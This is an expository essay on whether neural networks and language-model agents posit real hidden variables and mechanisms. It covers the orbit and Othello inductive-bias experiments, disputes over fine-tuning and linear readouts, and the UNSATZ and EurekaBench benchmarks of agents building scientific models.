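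A transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, learned to predict planets' motion from ten million simulated solar systems. Each system had up to ten planets and a star between half and five times as heavy as the Sun. The transformer received the planets' positions at regular intervals and predicted the next ones. On new solar systems, its mean squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from predicting that each planet stays where it is. A hundred steps ahead, it was still about 1,000 times smaller.

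Forecasts like these don't require a force. The simulation ignores the planets' pull on each other, so every planet follows a perfect ellipse, and a network could make the forecasts if it identified the ellipse and the planet's speed along it. The force matters for other questions, such as what happens after a collision. If a collision slowed a planet on a circular orbit by 10 per cent, Newton's theory implies that its year would become 23 per cent shorter, a change that can't be worked out from the old ellipse alone.

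### Respecting and distinguishing states

Vafa and colleagues call their method an inductive bias probe. A learning system's inductive bias is its tendency to prefer some generalisations over others when the data allow many. The probe starts from a postulated theory on which only certain facts about a situation matter. These facts make up the state, which for a planet in Newtonian mechanics consists of the masses, relative position and relative velocity. The researcher invents many small data sets in which the answers depend only on the state. For each one, the researcher fine-tunes a fresh copy of the network (trains it a little further) and records its answers to new inputs. The researcher then checks whether the network treats inputs with the same state alike and inputs with different states differently. The researcher doesn't mark the answers right or wrong, because a small data set leaves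 many answers open.

One of their examples is a counter that moves along a row of five squares, starting on the first. The network sees only the moves: left, right or stay. The sequences "right" and "stay, right" both end on square 2, while "right, right" ends on square 3. Suppose that a researcher labels the squares 0 or 1 at random, does this four times, and gets these answers from the fine-tuned networks:

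| Data set | "right" (square 2) | "stay, right" (square 2) | "right, right" (square 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Let $m_D(x)$ be the answer to input $x$ after fine-tuning on data set $D$, and let $\phi(x)$ be the state. The two measures are

$$\text{respecting state}=P\big(m_D(x)=m_D(x')\mid\phi(x)=\phi(x')\big),$$
$$\text{distinguishing state}=1-P\big(m_D(x)=m_D(x')\mid\phi(x)\neq\phi(x')\big).$$

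In the table, the two sequences that end on square 2 get the same answer in three of the four data sets, so the first measure is 0.75. Three of the eight comparisons between square 2 and square 3 differ, so the second is 0.375. A network that generalised by square would score 1 on the first and about 0.5 on the second, because random labels for two squares agree half the time. Both measures are necessary, since a network that always answers 0 would score 1 on the first but 0 on the second. Vafa and colleagues rescale both so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

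According to MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, a news article about the study, the networks did well on the simplest examples, but their performance fell quickly as the examples became more complex. With five squares, the transformer always predicted a legal move, but it scored only 0.48 for respecting state and 0.68 for distinguishing it. In the board game Othello, its predicted moves were also nearly always legal, and it scored 0.70 and 0.62. A transformer with no training on games scored 0.71 and 0.84 after the same fine-tuning.

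When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a network to reproduce the Othello board, it often produced a wrong board that allowed exactly the same next moves as the real one. It seems to have kept the distinctions that mattered for its original task and lost some others. But a network with low scores can still have learned something reusable. After fine-tuning to judge which player had more pieces, the transformer trained on Othello games was right 96 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for an untrained one.

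For the orbits, each state consisted of six numbers, and the answers in each invented data set were weighted sums of those numbers. The transformer often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

### The force experiment

By Newton's law, the force between a planet of mass $m_1$ and a star of mass $m_2$ at distance $r$ is proportional to $m_1m_2/r^2$. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the transformer on the orbits of the Sun's eight planets, giving it the true force at 1 per cent of the points. They scaled the forces so that the largest in each orbit was 1, which removes the masses from the problem. For example, Mars's distance from the Sun ranges from 1.38 to 1.67 times the Earth's, so the scaled force on Mars at its farthest point should be about 0.69. The transformer predicted both the size and the direction of the forces poorly.

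They then fine-tuned it to predict the unscaled size of the force in about 10,000 solar systems. They used symbolic regression on five samples of its predictions to look for a formula relating the predicted force to the true masses and distance. Each sample produced a different wrong formula, including $F\propto\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ and $F\propto\sin(r+8569.2+1/m_1)$.

For comparison, Vafa and colleagues gave a simple program the true masses, positions and velocities. For each new case, this program averaged the forces in the two most similar training cases. It contained no law of gravity either, but symbolic regression recovered Newton's law from its predictions in all five samples. So comparing cases using the right variables was enough to make the law recoverable from the predictions.

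The five wrong formulas are evidence that the network's predictions don't follow Newton's law, but they are little evidence that it contains five other laws. They all describe the predictions of one fine-tuned network, and symbolic regression will return some formula even for noise. If the masses are in units of the Sun's mass, $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ is practically constant, because no planet in the simulation is heavier than a thousandth of the Sun.

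The transformer also had a harder task than the comparison program, because a planet's path in this simulation doesn't depend on the planet's own mass. No amount of watching the orbit would reveal $m_1$. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by including two true forces from each test system in the training data. Given one force $F_1$ at distance $r_1$, the law fixes every other force in that orbit:

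$$F_2=F_1\left(\frac{r_1}{r_2}\right)^2.$$

They also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose orbits do depend on both masses. Symbolic regression on its force predictions gave $F\propto m_1e^{-r}$, which is also wrong.

The experiment is similar to BACON's reuse of a block's mass, but it checked whether anything the network had learned from positions would carry over to forces. This tests whether one posit serves both tasks, which accurate orbits alone can't show. It also gives researchers a way to apply Votsis's idea that the parts of a good hypothesis support each other. If the same posit produced the orbits and the forces, success with one should make success with the other more likely.

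### Whether fine-tuning erased the forces

In *From Observation to Insight*, Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026) call the orbit result the starkest example of the gap between prediction and explanation. They conclude that training has to encourage a network to form reusable mechanisms, because researchers can't later extract mechanisms it never formed. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue instead that the network had the information and that fine-tuning destroyed it.

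Internò and colleagues repeated the experiment but left the trained network unchanged and fitted a linear readout, which predicts the force as a weighted sum of the network's internal activations. On 50 sets of orbits outside the range of the training data, the readout's predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force. A linear readout from the raw positions reached only 0.45, and the fully fine-tuned network 0.05. In the neurons that fine-tuning had changed most, speed and distance had become harder to read, while mass had not. They blame the fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass.

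Fine-tuning can also make a network seem to have learned something it hadn't. In a simulated supernova, networks predicted the gas poorly, and readouts found almost no trace of its internal energy. Full fine-tuning still produced a correlation of 0.71 with the energy, apparently because it taught the network the energy during the test. This is a serious problem for any test that changes the network while measuring it, and it makes Vafa and colleagues' result weaker evidence than it first appeared.

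However, the readout doesn't establish that the network used a force. For a short time step $\Delta t$, a planet's acceleration is approximately

$$\mathbf a_t\approx\frac{\mathbf r_{t+1}-2\mathbf r_t+\mathbf r_{t-1}}{\Delta t^2},$$

where $\mathbf r_t$ is its position at time $t$. This is a weighted sum of three positions. A network that has worked out the next position by extending an ellipse could therefore pass a readout test for acceleration, at least roughly. The researchers also have to decide in advance to look for force. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, accepts such readouts as evidence that a network contains certain information, but not as part of what the network itself can do.

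Freeborn describes stronger evidence from Othello. Researchers altered a network's internal activity so that it encoded a different board, and the predicted moves changed to suit that board. The equivalent test for orbits would be to alter the encoded force and see whether the predicted position shifts as Newton's law requires.

### Ellipses or forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, accept that the original transformer lacked Newtonian forces and ask which assumptions would help a network to acquire them. They tried three:

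- Nearby positions should be similar inputs. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given the network no information about which bins were neighbours. Liu and colleagues used the coordinates themselves.
- Small errors should not accumulate. They added noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to recover from slightly wrong inputs.
- Only the recent past should matter. They limited how many past positions the network could see.

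The first two changes gave accurate forecasts, but the third determined which quantities the network encoded. Liu and colleagues fitted linear readouts for the force and for the ellipse's dimensions and orientation, and measured each by $R^2$, the share of the variation that the readout accounts for:

| Past positions visible | $R^2$ for force | $R^2$ for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
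| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

Rearranging the formula for acceleration suggests why a short context favours force:

$$\mathbf r_{t+1}\approx 2\mathbf r_t-\mathbf r_{t-1}+\mathbf a_t\,\Delta t^2.$$

With two positions available, the network only has to supply the acceleration, which in this simulation depends only on the planet's position. Two positions also determine the ellipse, but finding it takes more calculation. With a hundred positions, fitting a curve becomes effective and also averages out the noise. The networks with a long context made better forecasts, so anyone choosing between the models by accuracy would have picked the one that encoded ellipses.

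In the dispute about fine-tuning, the correlation of 0.91 that Internò and colleagues report seems compatible with a network that fits ellipses. It corresponds to an $R^2$ of about 0.83, and the network that Liu and colleagues class as fitting ellipses scored slightly higher than that on force. The comparison is loose because the two set-ups differ.

Liu and colleagues showed that their short-context network encodes force very accurately. They did not fine-tune it to predict forces or give it any other new task, so they did not show that it can use the force for anything besides predicting the next position. Their simulation was also simpler than the original, with a single time step and a star whose mass was always the same. If the mass varied, two positions would give the planet's velocity but not the strength of the pull, and the network would need at least a third position.

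### How much the designers put in

Limiting the network to two positions builds in a substantial part of Newton's theory, namely that a planet's current position and velocity determine its motion, whatever its earlier path. Liu and colleagues could choose this limit because they already knew the law. With an unfamiliar system, a researcher could try several limits, but the right one would not necessarily produce the most accurate forecasts.

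Freeborn raises the question of credit with a more extreme case, two networks fitted to Tycho Brahe's observations of Mars. One learned the planet's position in the sky directly as a function of the date. It reproduced the observations and captured regularities such as Mars's periodic backward motion, but did not provide an orbit. The other calculated the position from an ellipse around the Sun, with Kepler's rule for the planet's changing speed built in. It found an eccentricity of 0.096 and a period of 687.05 days, close to the modern values of 0.093 and 687 days.

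The designer of the second network specified that the orbit was an ellipse, and the network estimated the ellipse's parameters from the data. Freeborn notes that this can be seen as giving the answer away, or as similar to the work of Kepler, who also searched among a limited set of geometrical curves. Either way, the network didn't discover that planets move in ellipses. The data could still have contradicted the narrower claim that the orbit isn't a circle, since the estimated eccentricity could have been near zero.

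Liu and colleagues left more open. They specified how much of the past the network could use, but it had to learn from the orbits how gravitational pull depends on distance. Their result therefore supports Posner and colleagues' view that the design of training matters. It also suggests that a fairly general assumption can be enough, at least when it happens to suit the system.

### Why this says little about language-model agents

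Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on three language models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five solar systems, they gave the models 450 positions of a planet and the true size of the force at ten of them, without saying that these numbers were forces. Most of the models' estimates for the remaining points were poor. The test measured whether the models would recognise an unlabelled quantity from a few examples, and a model that failed it might still apply Newton's law correctly when asked for a force. All three companies have since released much stronger models.

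The main experiment is even less informative about current agents. Its transformer had about 109 million adjustable weights and was trained only on coordinates, whereas a language model's training data already includes Newton's law. If an agent used the law to predict forces, that would show only that it can apply a known posit to a new task. Freeborn leaves language models aside for a related reason: one would first have to ask whether they understand language, and then whether this gives them any understanding of the world.

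An agent can also write its model as equations or code, with the hidden variables named, and then run it. Scientists can then read the model's posits without searching the language model's activations. The written model may not reflect how the language model reached it, but other scientists would reuse the written model, and they can test it on a new task without fine-tuning.

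## UNSATZ: AI agents that must decide which hidden variables exist

When an agent writes its model as equations, scientists can see which hidden variables it posits, but with real data they rarely know which ones exist. *UNSATZ* (Ji, Wang and Sun, November 2026) avoids this problem by having agents investigate simulated systems whose equations are known to the researchers. The benchmark takes its name from *ansatz*, the physicists' word for the trial form of a model. Most earlier benchmarks supply the variables or limit the form of the answer. In UNSATZ, the agent must work out the model structure itself, including the number of latent states, which are changing quantities that no instrument measures directly.

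### Buying experiments

Each simulated system, or world, is a short program that a generator writes from a private random seed. In most domains the generator also rejects any candidate that matches one of 300 named laws. An agent therefore can't succeed by recalling a result from its training data. Most worlds change over time according to equations of the form

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=f(x,z,u),\qquad \frac{dz}{dt}=g(x,z,u),\qquad y=h(x,z)+\text{noise},$$

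where $dx/dt$, or $\dot x$ for short, is the rate at which $x$ changes. In an ecology world, $x$ stands for two populations that the agent can set or disturb, $z$ for hidden stores of food, and $u$ for the rate of a nutrient feed. The readings $y$ depend on the states through the sensors, $h$, and contain random noise. All three functions also contain numerical coefficients. The agent has to find $f$, $g$ and $h$ without knowing how many quantities $z$ contains.

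The agent starts with a short description of the setting, a list of the measured signals (channels), a price list and a warning that some channels may be uninformative. In one ecology world it has 243 units to spend, at these prices:

| Experiment | Price |
|---|---|
| Standard run | 2 |
| Run from chosen starting populations | 3 |
| Sudden addition to one population | 6 |
| Holding one population fixed for a while | 8 |
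| Run at a different feed rate | 10 |
| Probe: a wider range of starting populations, up to three times as long | 14 |
| Assay: the exact value of one latent state at one moment | 15 |

These experiments answer different questions. A sudden addition to one of two populations shows how they compete. If they compete directly, the other's growth slows at once, but if they compete through a shared food supply, the effect builds up as the food runs down. An assay measures a latent state directly, like a thermometer placed in the wall of a water tank. An agent can also use assays to find out how many latent states there are, because asking for a third when there are only two returns nothing, though the request still counts against it.

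The agent writes its hypothesis as a program in the same modelling language that defines the worlds, and declares which of its variables are latent. It can't run its own code. Every agent's programs go through the same fitter, so no agent can gain an advantage through better curve fitting. The fitter chooses up to 16 coefficients for each program by minimising the squared error on all the runs the agent has bought. It then returns the coefficients, the overall training error and the error on each run.

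After the investigation, Ji and colleagues score the last program the agent submitted on three groups of experiments it never saw: conditions outside the ordinary range, interventions (including kinds the agent couldn't buy), and runs several times longer than usual. For each group $\tau$ they calculate

$$E_\tau=\operatorname{mean}\left(\frac{\mathrm{RMSE}(\hat y_j,\,y_j^\star)}{n_{\tau j}}\right),\qquad E=\max_\tau E_\tau .$$

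The numerator is the typical distance between the predicted signal $\hat y_j$ and the true noiseless signal $y_j^\star$. The denominator measures how much the true signal varies in the group. The mean is over the group's experiments and the informative channels. The agent solves the world if $E<0.1$, so even in the worst group the error has to be below a tenth of the system's variation. A model that always predicted the average would have an error of about 1. For the 16 worlds that involve chance, Ji and colleagues compare distributions of outcomes instead.

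### What the failing agents lacked

Nine language models solved between 21 and 60 per cent of the 80 worlds. OpenAI's GPT 6 Astra solved 48, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 solved 38, and none of the others solved more than 24. Both companies have since released newer versions. Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November (Rojas, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, 2026). Older methods, including symbolic regression and neural networks, together solved only 14 of the 64 worlds without randomness, while GPT 6 Astra solved 39 and Claude Fable 5.1 solved 31. Nothing changes over time in 10 of the 14 worlds that the older methods solved.

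An agent can fail because it chose the wrong experiments or because it proposed the wrong structure. To separate these causes, Ji and colleagues fitted the true equations, with their coefficients left unknown, to the data each failing agent had collected. In 268 of 490 failed investigations (55 per cent), the fitted equations passed the hidden tests. In another 180, they passed only when the fitter started from the true coefficients, so the data were adequate but the coefficients were hard to find. In the remaining 42, the data did not determine the coefficients.

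UNSATZ also swapped structures and data between agents. In the worlds that GPT 6 Astra solved, its structure passed in 193 of 210 cases when fitted to a failing agent's data. The failing agents' structures passed in only 11 of 197 cases when fitted to GPT 6 Astra's data, so more runs would not have made most of these models pass.

However, data can be enough to fit the right structure but not enough to distinguish it from its rivals, so the 55 per cent doesn't show that a better reasoner would have found the answer in the same data. An agent that suspects a hidden food store will also choose different experiments from one that doesn't. Wiemann, Smith and colleagues (2026) tested older models on simulated particles with unusual forces in *DiscoverPhysics*, a benchmark that also grades explanations. The strongest models consistently failed in worlds with hidden structure, such as unseen particles,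 and Wiemann and colleagues attribute this mainly to insufficient experimentation. The two diagnoses are compatible if agents choose poor experiments because they haven't thought of the right posit.

### A revision that fitted better and predicted worse

One investigation by DeepSeek v4.1 Flash shows how an agent can be led astray by its own fit. The world was an ecology with two measured populations, $a$ and $b$, and a third channel. In the agent's first model, the second population obeyed

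$$\dot b=-\left(p+\frac{q}{u}\right)b-r\,b^2-0.054\,b^3,$$

where $p$, $q$ and $r$ are fitted coefficients. Whatever the other terms do, the cubic term stops the population from growing without limit. In its final model, the agent dropped the cubic term and let the quadratic one depend on the feed:

$$\dot b=-\left(p'+\frac{q'}{u}\right)b+\left(\frac{0.189}{u}-0.191\right)b^2.$$

On the same eight runs, the final model's training error was 76 per cent lower, but its error on the hidden tests rose from 0.29 to 126.

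At the lowest feed rate the agent could choose, $u=0.3$, the final equation becomes

$$\dot b=-0.427\,b+0.441\,b^2.$$

A population below 0.97 shrinks, but one above 0.97 grows faster and faster. The agent's low-feed runs never reached 0.97, so its data didn't show the problem. One of the hidden tests started the population at about 7.3, at a feed rate where the threshold was 1.8, and the prediction went to infinity.

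The agent didn't need an extreme test to discover this. Ordinary runs in the ecology worlds can start from a population of 1.25. From there, at the lowest feed rate, the equation reaches infinity after

$$t=\frac{1}{0.427}\ln\frac{1.25}{1.25-0.97}\approx 3.5$$

units of time, less than half the length of a standard run. A single run could have refuted the model. A statistical penalty would not have caught the error, because the revision added only three coefficients. If the eight runs had the standard 25 readings on each of three channels, and the errors were independent and normal, it improved the Akaike score by about 850.

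The agent's hidden variables were no better. The third channel was uninformative: it repeated the second population with a delay of two readings, and the scoring ignored it. To reproduce it, the agent posited two latent states,

$$\dot c_1=k\,(b-c_1),\qquad \dot c_2=k\,(c_1-c_2),$$

with a value of $k$ that could change early in the run. Here $c_1$ follows $b$ with a lag, and $c_2$ follows $c_1$ with a further lag. The real system had two hidden food stores, but every latent state in the four programs the agent submitted served only to copy the delayed signal. Neither $c_1$ nor $c_2$ appears in the equations for the populations, so someone could delete both without changing a single prediction about $a$ or $b$. This makes them clear examples of ad hoc patches. As a summary of a delay they are reasonable, but they used up 7 of the final model's 15 fitted coefficients.

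Other agents did much the same with uninformative channels. Of 127 final models for worlds that contained such channels, 115 predicted at least one of them, although the agents had been warned in the instructions that some channels might carry no information.

### How much the training error misled agents

Agents submitted more than one model in 510 investigations, and in 235 of these the last model predicted worse than an earlier one. Ji and colleagues examined 48 cases in which the agent had fitted both models to the same data, and in 35 of them the worse model had the lower training error. But agents replaced a model that solved the world with one that didn't in only 7 of all 720 investigations. These revisions mostly worsened models that were already failing, so choosing revisions by training error accounts for few of the failures by itself.

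Agents could have checked their models more carefully with the tools they had. The fitter accepts limits on each coefficient, so an agent could fix the coefficients at their fitted values, request another run, and ask for the error on that run alone. This would be a held-out test until the agent used the run for fitting. More generally, Ji and colleagues recommend testing a model where it could fail rather than where it was fitted.

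Their hidden tests also suggest where such failures are likely to appear. Of the 321 final models that ran properly but failed in deterministic worlds, 163 had matched the agent's own data to within about a tenth of its variation. The largest errors came from out-of-range conditions for 154 models, long runs for 145, and interventions for only 22. If Ji and colleagues had scored interventions alone, GPT 6 Astra would have solved 68 worlds instead of 48, and Claude 64 instead of 38.

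This result is a little surprising, because scientists often treat intervention as the best test of a mechanism. One likely reason for it is that holding a variable fixed stops errors in that variable's equation from building up, whereas a long run lets them accumulate. An extreme starting value also takes the model into a range where two curves that previously agreed now differ. Interventions still help show which variable acts on which, but a model that predicts their results may be wrong elsewhere.

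### Counting hidden variables is not enough

Worlds with latent states were much harder than worlds without them. The table leaves out the network worlds, in which the agent can measure every node:

| Worlds | Agents | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| No latent states | All nine | 96 of 135 (71%) |
| At least one latent state | All nine | 43 of 189 (23%) |
| Two or three latent states | All nine | 14 of 117 (12%) |
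| 18 worlds, latent states hidden | Four | 8 of 72 (11%) |
| The same 18 worlds, latent states recorded | Four | 17 of 72 (24%) |
| No latent states | The same four | 45 of 60 (75%) |

To test whether agents failed because they couldn't see the latent states, Ji and colleagues gave four of the agents 18 of these worlds again, with every latent state recorded on an extra channel and nothing else changed. The agents solved about twice as many, but still far fewer than in worlds without latent states. Most of the difference between the two kinds of world must therefore come from something other than the states being hidden, presumably more complicated equations.

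The assay results had already suggested the same conclusion. Nine agents each investigated 18 worlds, making 162 investigations. In 122 of them the agent bought an assay, and in 76 it asked for a latent state beyond the last one and so learned how many there were. Of the 69 final models with the right number of latent states, 8 solved their world, compared with 11 of the other 93. Both rates are about 12 per cent, so getting the number right made no visible difference.

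Agents had the same trouble when they could measure every variable. In one network world, GPT 6 Astra and DeepSeek both identified all sixteen links among twelve nodes. DeepSeek assumed that a node responds in proportion to its difference $d$ from its neighbour, while GPT 6 Astra used $\tanh d$, which levels off for large differences. Ordinary runs start with differences of at most 0.4, where the two responses differ by at most about 5 per cent. The out-of-range tests can start with differences of up to 2.4, at which the proportional response is almost two and a half times too large. DeepSeek's model also left out the nodes' own nonlinear behaviour. Its error was 0.97, hardly better than predicting the average, while GPT 6 Astra's was 0.094.

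The claim that a hidden variable exists is rather weak until someone specifies how the variable changes and what it acts on, as Pauli and Fermi did for the neutrino. In UNSATZ, an agent can spend resources to learn that a second food store exists and still not know how the populations use it.

### Taking a program to another world

An agent that has found a real mechanism should be able to reuse it wherever the mechanism acts. Ji and colleagues tested this with sets of three worlds. They built the same mechanism into a first world and a related world, but attached it to different variables and surrounded it with different equations in each. The third world, a control, was identical to the related one except that a different expression replaced the mechanism.

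An agent investigated the first world. Fresh copies of the agent then investigated the related world and the control world. Some started with no program, some with the final program from the first investigation, and some with the true program of the first world.

| Starting point | Related world solved | Control world solved |
|---|---|---|
| No program | 4 of 35 | 1 of 35 |
| The agent's own program | 6 of 35 | 0 of 35 |
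| The true program | 10 of 36 | 2 of 36 |

An agent's own program helped when it was correct. Agents that had solved the first world solved the related one in 5 of 6 cases, and the rest did so in 1 of 29. Across both sources, agents with a correct program solved the related world in 15 of 42 attempts, and agents without one did so in 5 of 64.

A correct program helped only where the mechanism was present. In the control world, which lacks the mechanism, agents with a correct program succeeded in 2 of 42 attempts and agents without one in 1 of 64, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This rules out the explanation that a correct program helps simply as an example of how to write one, because it should then have helped in the control world too.

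The transfer result is better evidence about posits than a forecast for the original world would be, because the agent had to fit the mechanism into new equations. But it comes from only four sets of worlds, and agents with the true program still failed in the related world 26 times out of 36. Ji and colleagues also knew which worlds shared a mechanism, whereas a scientist whose mechanism fails in a new system can't immediately tell whether it was wrong or just doesn't act there.

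### Different hidden variables, same predictions

Of the 230 final models that passed the hidden tests, only 6 had exactly the same terms as the true program. This matters little, because different formulas can produce nearly the same curve. But 25 of the 230 had a different number of latent states from the true program. Ji and colleagues had already discounted any latent state that could not affect a scored channel, so useless copies of a delayed signal don't explain the mismatch.

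A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose that a population $x$ lives on two foods, $z_1$ and $z_2$, which nourish it equally and which it eats at the same rate:

$$\dot x=x\,(z_1+z_2-m),\qquad \dot z_1=a_1u-(k+vx)z_1,\qquad \dot z_2=a_2u-(k+vx)z_2.$$

Now let $Z=z_1+z_2$ be the total amount of food. Adding the last two equations gives

$$\dot x=x\,(Z-m),\qquad \dot Z=(a_1+a_2)u-(k+vx)Z.$$

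The model with one food makes the same predictions about the population as the model with two. Changing the length of the run, the starting population or the feed rate can't distinguish them, and neither can any intervention on the population, but an assay of $z_1$ could. The smaller model gets the number of foods wrong, though it could be defended on the grounds that the total amount of food is a real quantity.

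Models can also pass without being exactly equivalent to the truth, because the pass rule tolerates some error. Only half of the 230 would have passed with a limit of 0.02 instead of 0.1. GPT 6 Astra's solution to the ecology world with a budget of 243 is a case of this kind. The agent spent 105 units on seven assays, established that there were exactly two hidden food stores, compared models with one and two, and solved the world with an error of 0.091. In the true system, each population eats from one store but depletes only the *other* population's store. In the agent's model, both populations deplete both stores. For the first store, $r$, the fitted equation was

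$$\dot r=0.080\,u-(0.130+0.012\,x_1+0.009\,x_2)\,r.$$

When both populations are near 1, they account for only about a seventh of the store's losses, so which population is responsible has little effect on the forecast. But an ecologist who used the agent's model to learn whether a population limits its own food supply would wrongly conclude that it does.

Passing the tests is still evidence that a model has the right structure. Among the models that passed, 77 per cent had the same dependencies between variables as the true program, compared with 43 per cent of those that failed. Nearly a quarter of the models that passed were therefore wrong about which variables exist or how they affect each other. With real data, where the true structure is unknown, a scientist would need some further measurement to identify these models.

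UNSATZ makes this comparison possible by using simulated worlds, where the latent states are written into the program and an assay can read them without error, unlike real instruments. In some ways the task is also harder than ordinary research, because the agents could not write their own analysis code and had little background theory to rely on in an invented ecology.

The modelling language gives the agents help they would not have in real research. Every true model can be written in it, using a fixed list of functions that the agents receive at the start. The language is fairly broad. Ji and colleagues found that it could express 362 of 368 textbook models within the benchmark's limits. But the agents never have to invent a new kind of term, whereas Planck had to go beyond the assumptions of classical physics.

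## EurekaBench: accurate predictions and missing explanations

Ji and colleagues could compare each agent's model with the program that produced the data, but scientists working on an open problem have no such program. *EurekaBench* (Geng, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) therefore tests what an agent's proposed mechanism explains besides the measurements it predicts, and scores explanation separately from prediction.

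### Twenty-six partly solved problems

EurekaBench consists of 26 research problems that scientists have partly solved: ten in neuroscience, seven in astrophysics, three each in plasma physics and computer science, two in geophysics and one in chemistry. Geng and colleagues developed them with ten specialists. For each problem, the agent receives an observation that puzzled the specialists and software on which it can experiment. It has to submit a written mechanism, a program that makes predictions from it, and a log of its experiments. Each submission gets three scores:

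- Scientific constraints: the mechanism must not contradict basic assumptions of the field, and one violation is enough to fail.
- Predictive accuracy: the program earns between 0 and 1 on each of several measures of its predictions for held-out data, and the score is the average.
- Scientific insights: the score is the share of yes-or-no questions, of the form "Does the discovered mechanism explain/establish ...?", that a judge can answer with yes. There are 306 questions, about twelve per problem.

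A combined score pools the points for prediction and insights, but is zero if the mechanism fails a constraint. Two AI models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol, separately judge the constraints and the insights. To credit an insight, a judge must show step by step how it follows from the mechanism. The judge may run more experiments, but may not alter the mechanism or rely on its own knowledge of the subject.

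### How Antarctic ice flows

One of the geophysics problems concerns ice shelves, the floating edges of the Antarctic ice sheet. Ice under stress flows slowly, and glaciologists usually describe this with a power law,

$$\dot\varepsilon=A\tau^{n},$$

where $\tau$ is the stress, $\dot\varepsilon$ is the rate at which the ice deforms, and $A$ and $n$ are constants. The exponent matters a great deal for forecasts. Doubling the stress makes the ice deform eight times as fast if $n=3$, but only twice as fast if $n=1$.

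The human solution comes from Wang, Lai and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning the flow law of Antarctic ice shelves*. They trained neural networks to match satellite measurements of ice shelves and obey the equations for the balance of forces in the ice. An earlier version of the work, *Accessing ice effective viscosity using physics-informed deep learning* (Yongji and Lai, 2023), found exponents between 1 and 3 near the grounding line, where the ice starts to float and the flow compresses it. This agreed with laboratory experiments, but farther out, where the flow stretches the ice, it did not behave as it does in the laboratory. Wang and colleagues conclude that the compressed ice deforms by a combination of processes that depends on grain size, and that the stretched ice is anisotropic, meaning its resistance depends on the direction of the force.

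Anisotropy could easily be a patch. The balance of forces gives two equations at each point, one for each horizontal direction. If the ice has a single unknown viscosity there, it may be that no value satisfies both equations, so the model can fail. Adding a second viscosity for a second direction leaves no spare equation to test the model, which can then fit many more kinds of flow. The resulting maps also show the suture zones, bands that keep cracks from spreading, and glaciologists can locate these in other ways, which is some evidence that anisotropy is more than a patch.

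In EurekaBench, the agent writes its own solver for the ice shelf's flow and thickness, and can change the viscosity, the boundary conditions and the shape of the shelf. Nine insight questions then test the agent's mechanism. They include why stretched and compressed ice behave differently, how direction affects the ice's resistance, and what must be measured to work out its viscosity. An agent with an accurate table of viscosities could predict the flow without being able to answer any of these questions.

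According to an extract from its log, Claude Fable 5.1 tried a law in which the ice's resistance depends on the direction of flow, but the training error stalled at about twenty times that of the isotropic model. The agent traced the problem to places where the ice hardly moves, so the direction of flow means little. It also rejected one quick repair because it would have silently dropped terms from the equations. This is careful numerical work, but Geng and colleagues print the passage as an example of an unclear explanation. The passage is mostly about program settings, and a glaciologist would not learn from it why the ice should have a preferred direction.

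### The scores

| | Prediction (%) | Insights (%) | Problems with a constraint failure | Combined (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 47.4 | 42.4 | 15 of 26 | 29.8 |
| GPT 6 Astra | 47.4 | 29.4 | 10 of 26 | 28.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 42.9 | 36.2 | 15 of 26 | 27.3 |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 41.9 | 25.9 | 17 of 26 | 19.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 42.7 | 26.9 | 16 of 26 | 18.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 29.9 | 24.4 | 15 of 26 | 14.6 |
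| Kimi K3 | 28.8 | 25.2 | 16 of 26 | 12.9 |
| Human reference | 48.8 | 69.7 | 0 of 26 | 63.7 |

Geng and colleagues write in their abstract that agents predict more accurately than human scientists. On average, no agent did, although the best two came within 1.4 points. The constraint failures also need qualifying, because a problem counts as failed if either of the two judges finds a violation.

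The human reference is the current state of research on each problem, not the result of a person taking the same test. For the ice shelves, that research relied on neural networks. Ching-Yao Lai, the study's senior author, told SciTechDaily that AI can teach scientists something new but "still needs to be bound by some physical laws". So for this problem at least, the table compares agents working alone with scientists who decided which laws a network had to satisfy.

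Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT 6 Astra predicted equally well, but their insight scores differ by 13 points. Geng and colleagues also compared every pair of agents on the same problem, and in about 40 per cent of cases the more accurate agent had the lower insight score. If the two scores were unrelated, this would happen half the time, so accuracy is a weak guide to explanation.

### Reasons to doubt the size of the gap

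Geng and colleagues infer that agents treat the discovery of mechanisms as an optimisation task. The 40-point gap between GPT 6 Astra and the human reference is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because part of the gap comes from how they built the test. Some of the insight questions are based on findings from the same human studies that serve as the reference. Others come from open questions in those studies or from the specialists' own ideas, which is presumably why the reference scores only 70 per cent. An agent that found something true and unexpected would get no credit for it unless a question happened to cover it.

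In one experiment, Geng and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5.1 the insight questions in advance. Points from insights then raised its combined score by 32.5 percentage points on a problem about a worm's nervous system and by 15.8 on one about a fusion reactor. Telling it only that a good mechanism should be useful for future research added 10.0 and 7.9. Geng and colleagues call advance questions unnatural, because scientists who first meet a puzzle don't know what its solution will teach them. That's true, but the human reference had a similar advantage wherever a question came from its own results. The experiment covers only two problems and one model, but it indicates that the agent could have supported many more of the insights if it had known which ones to look for.

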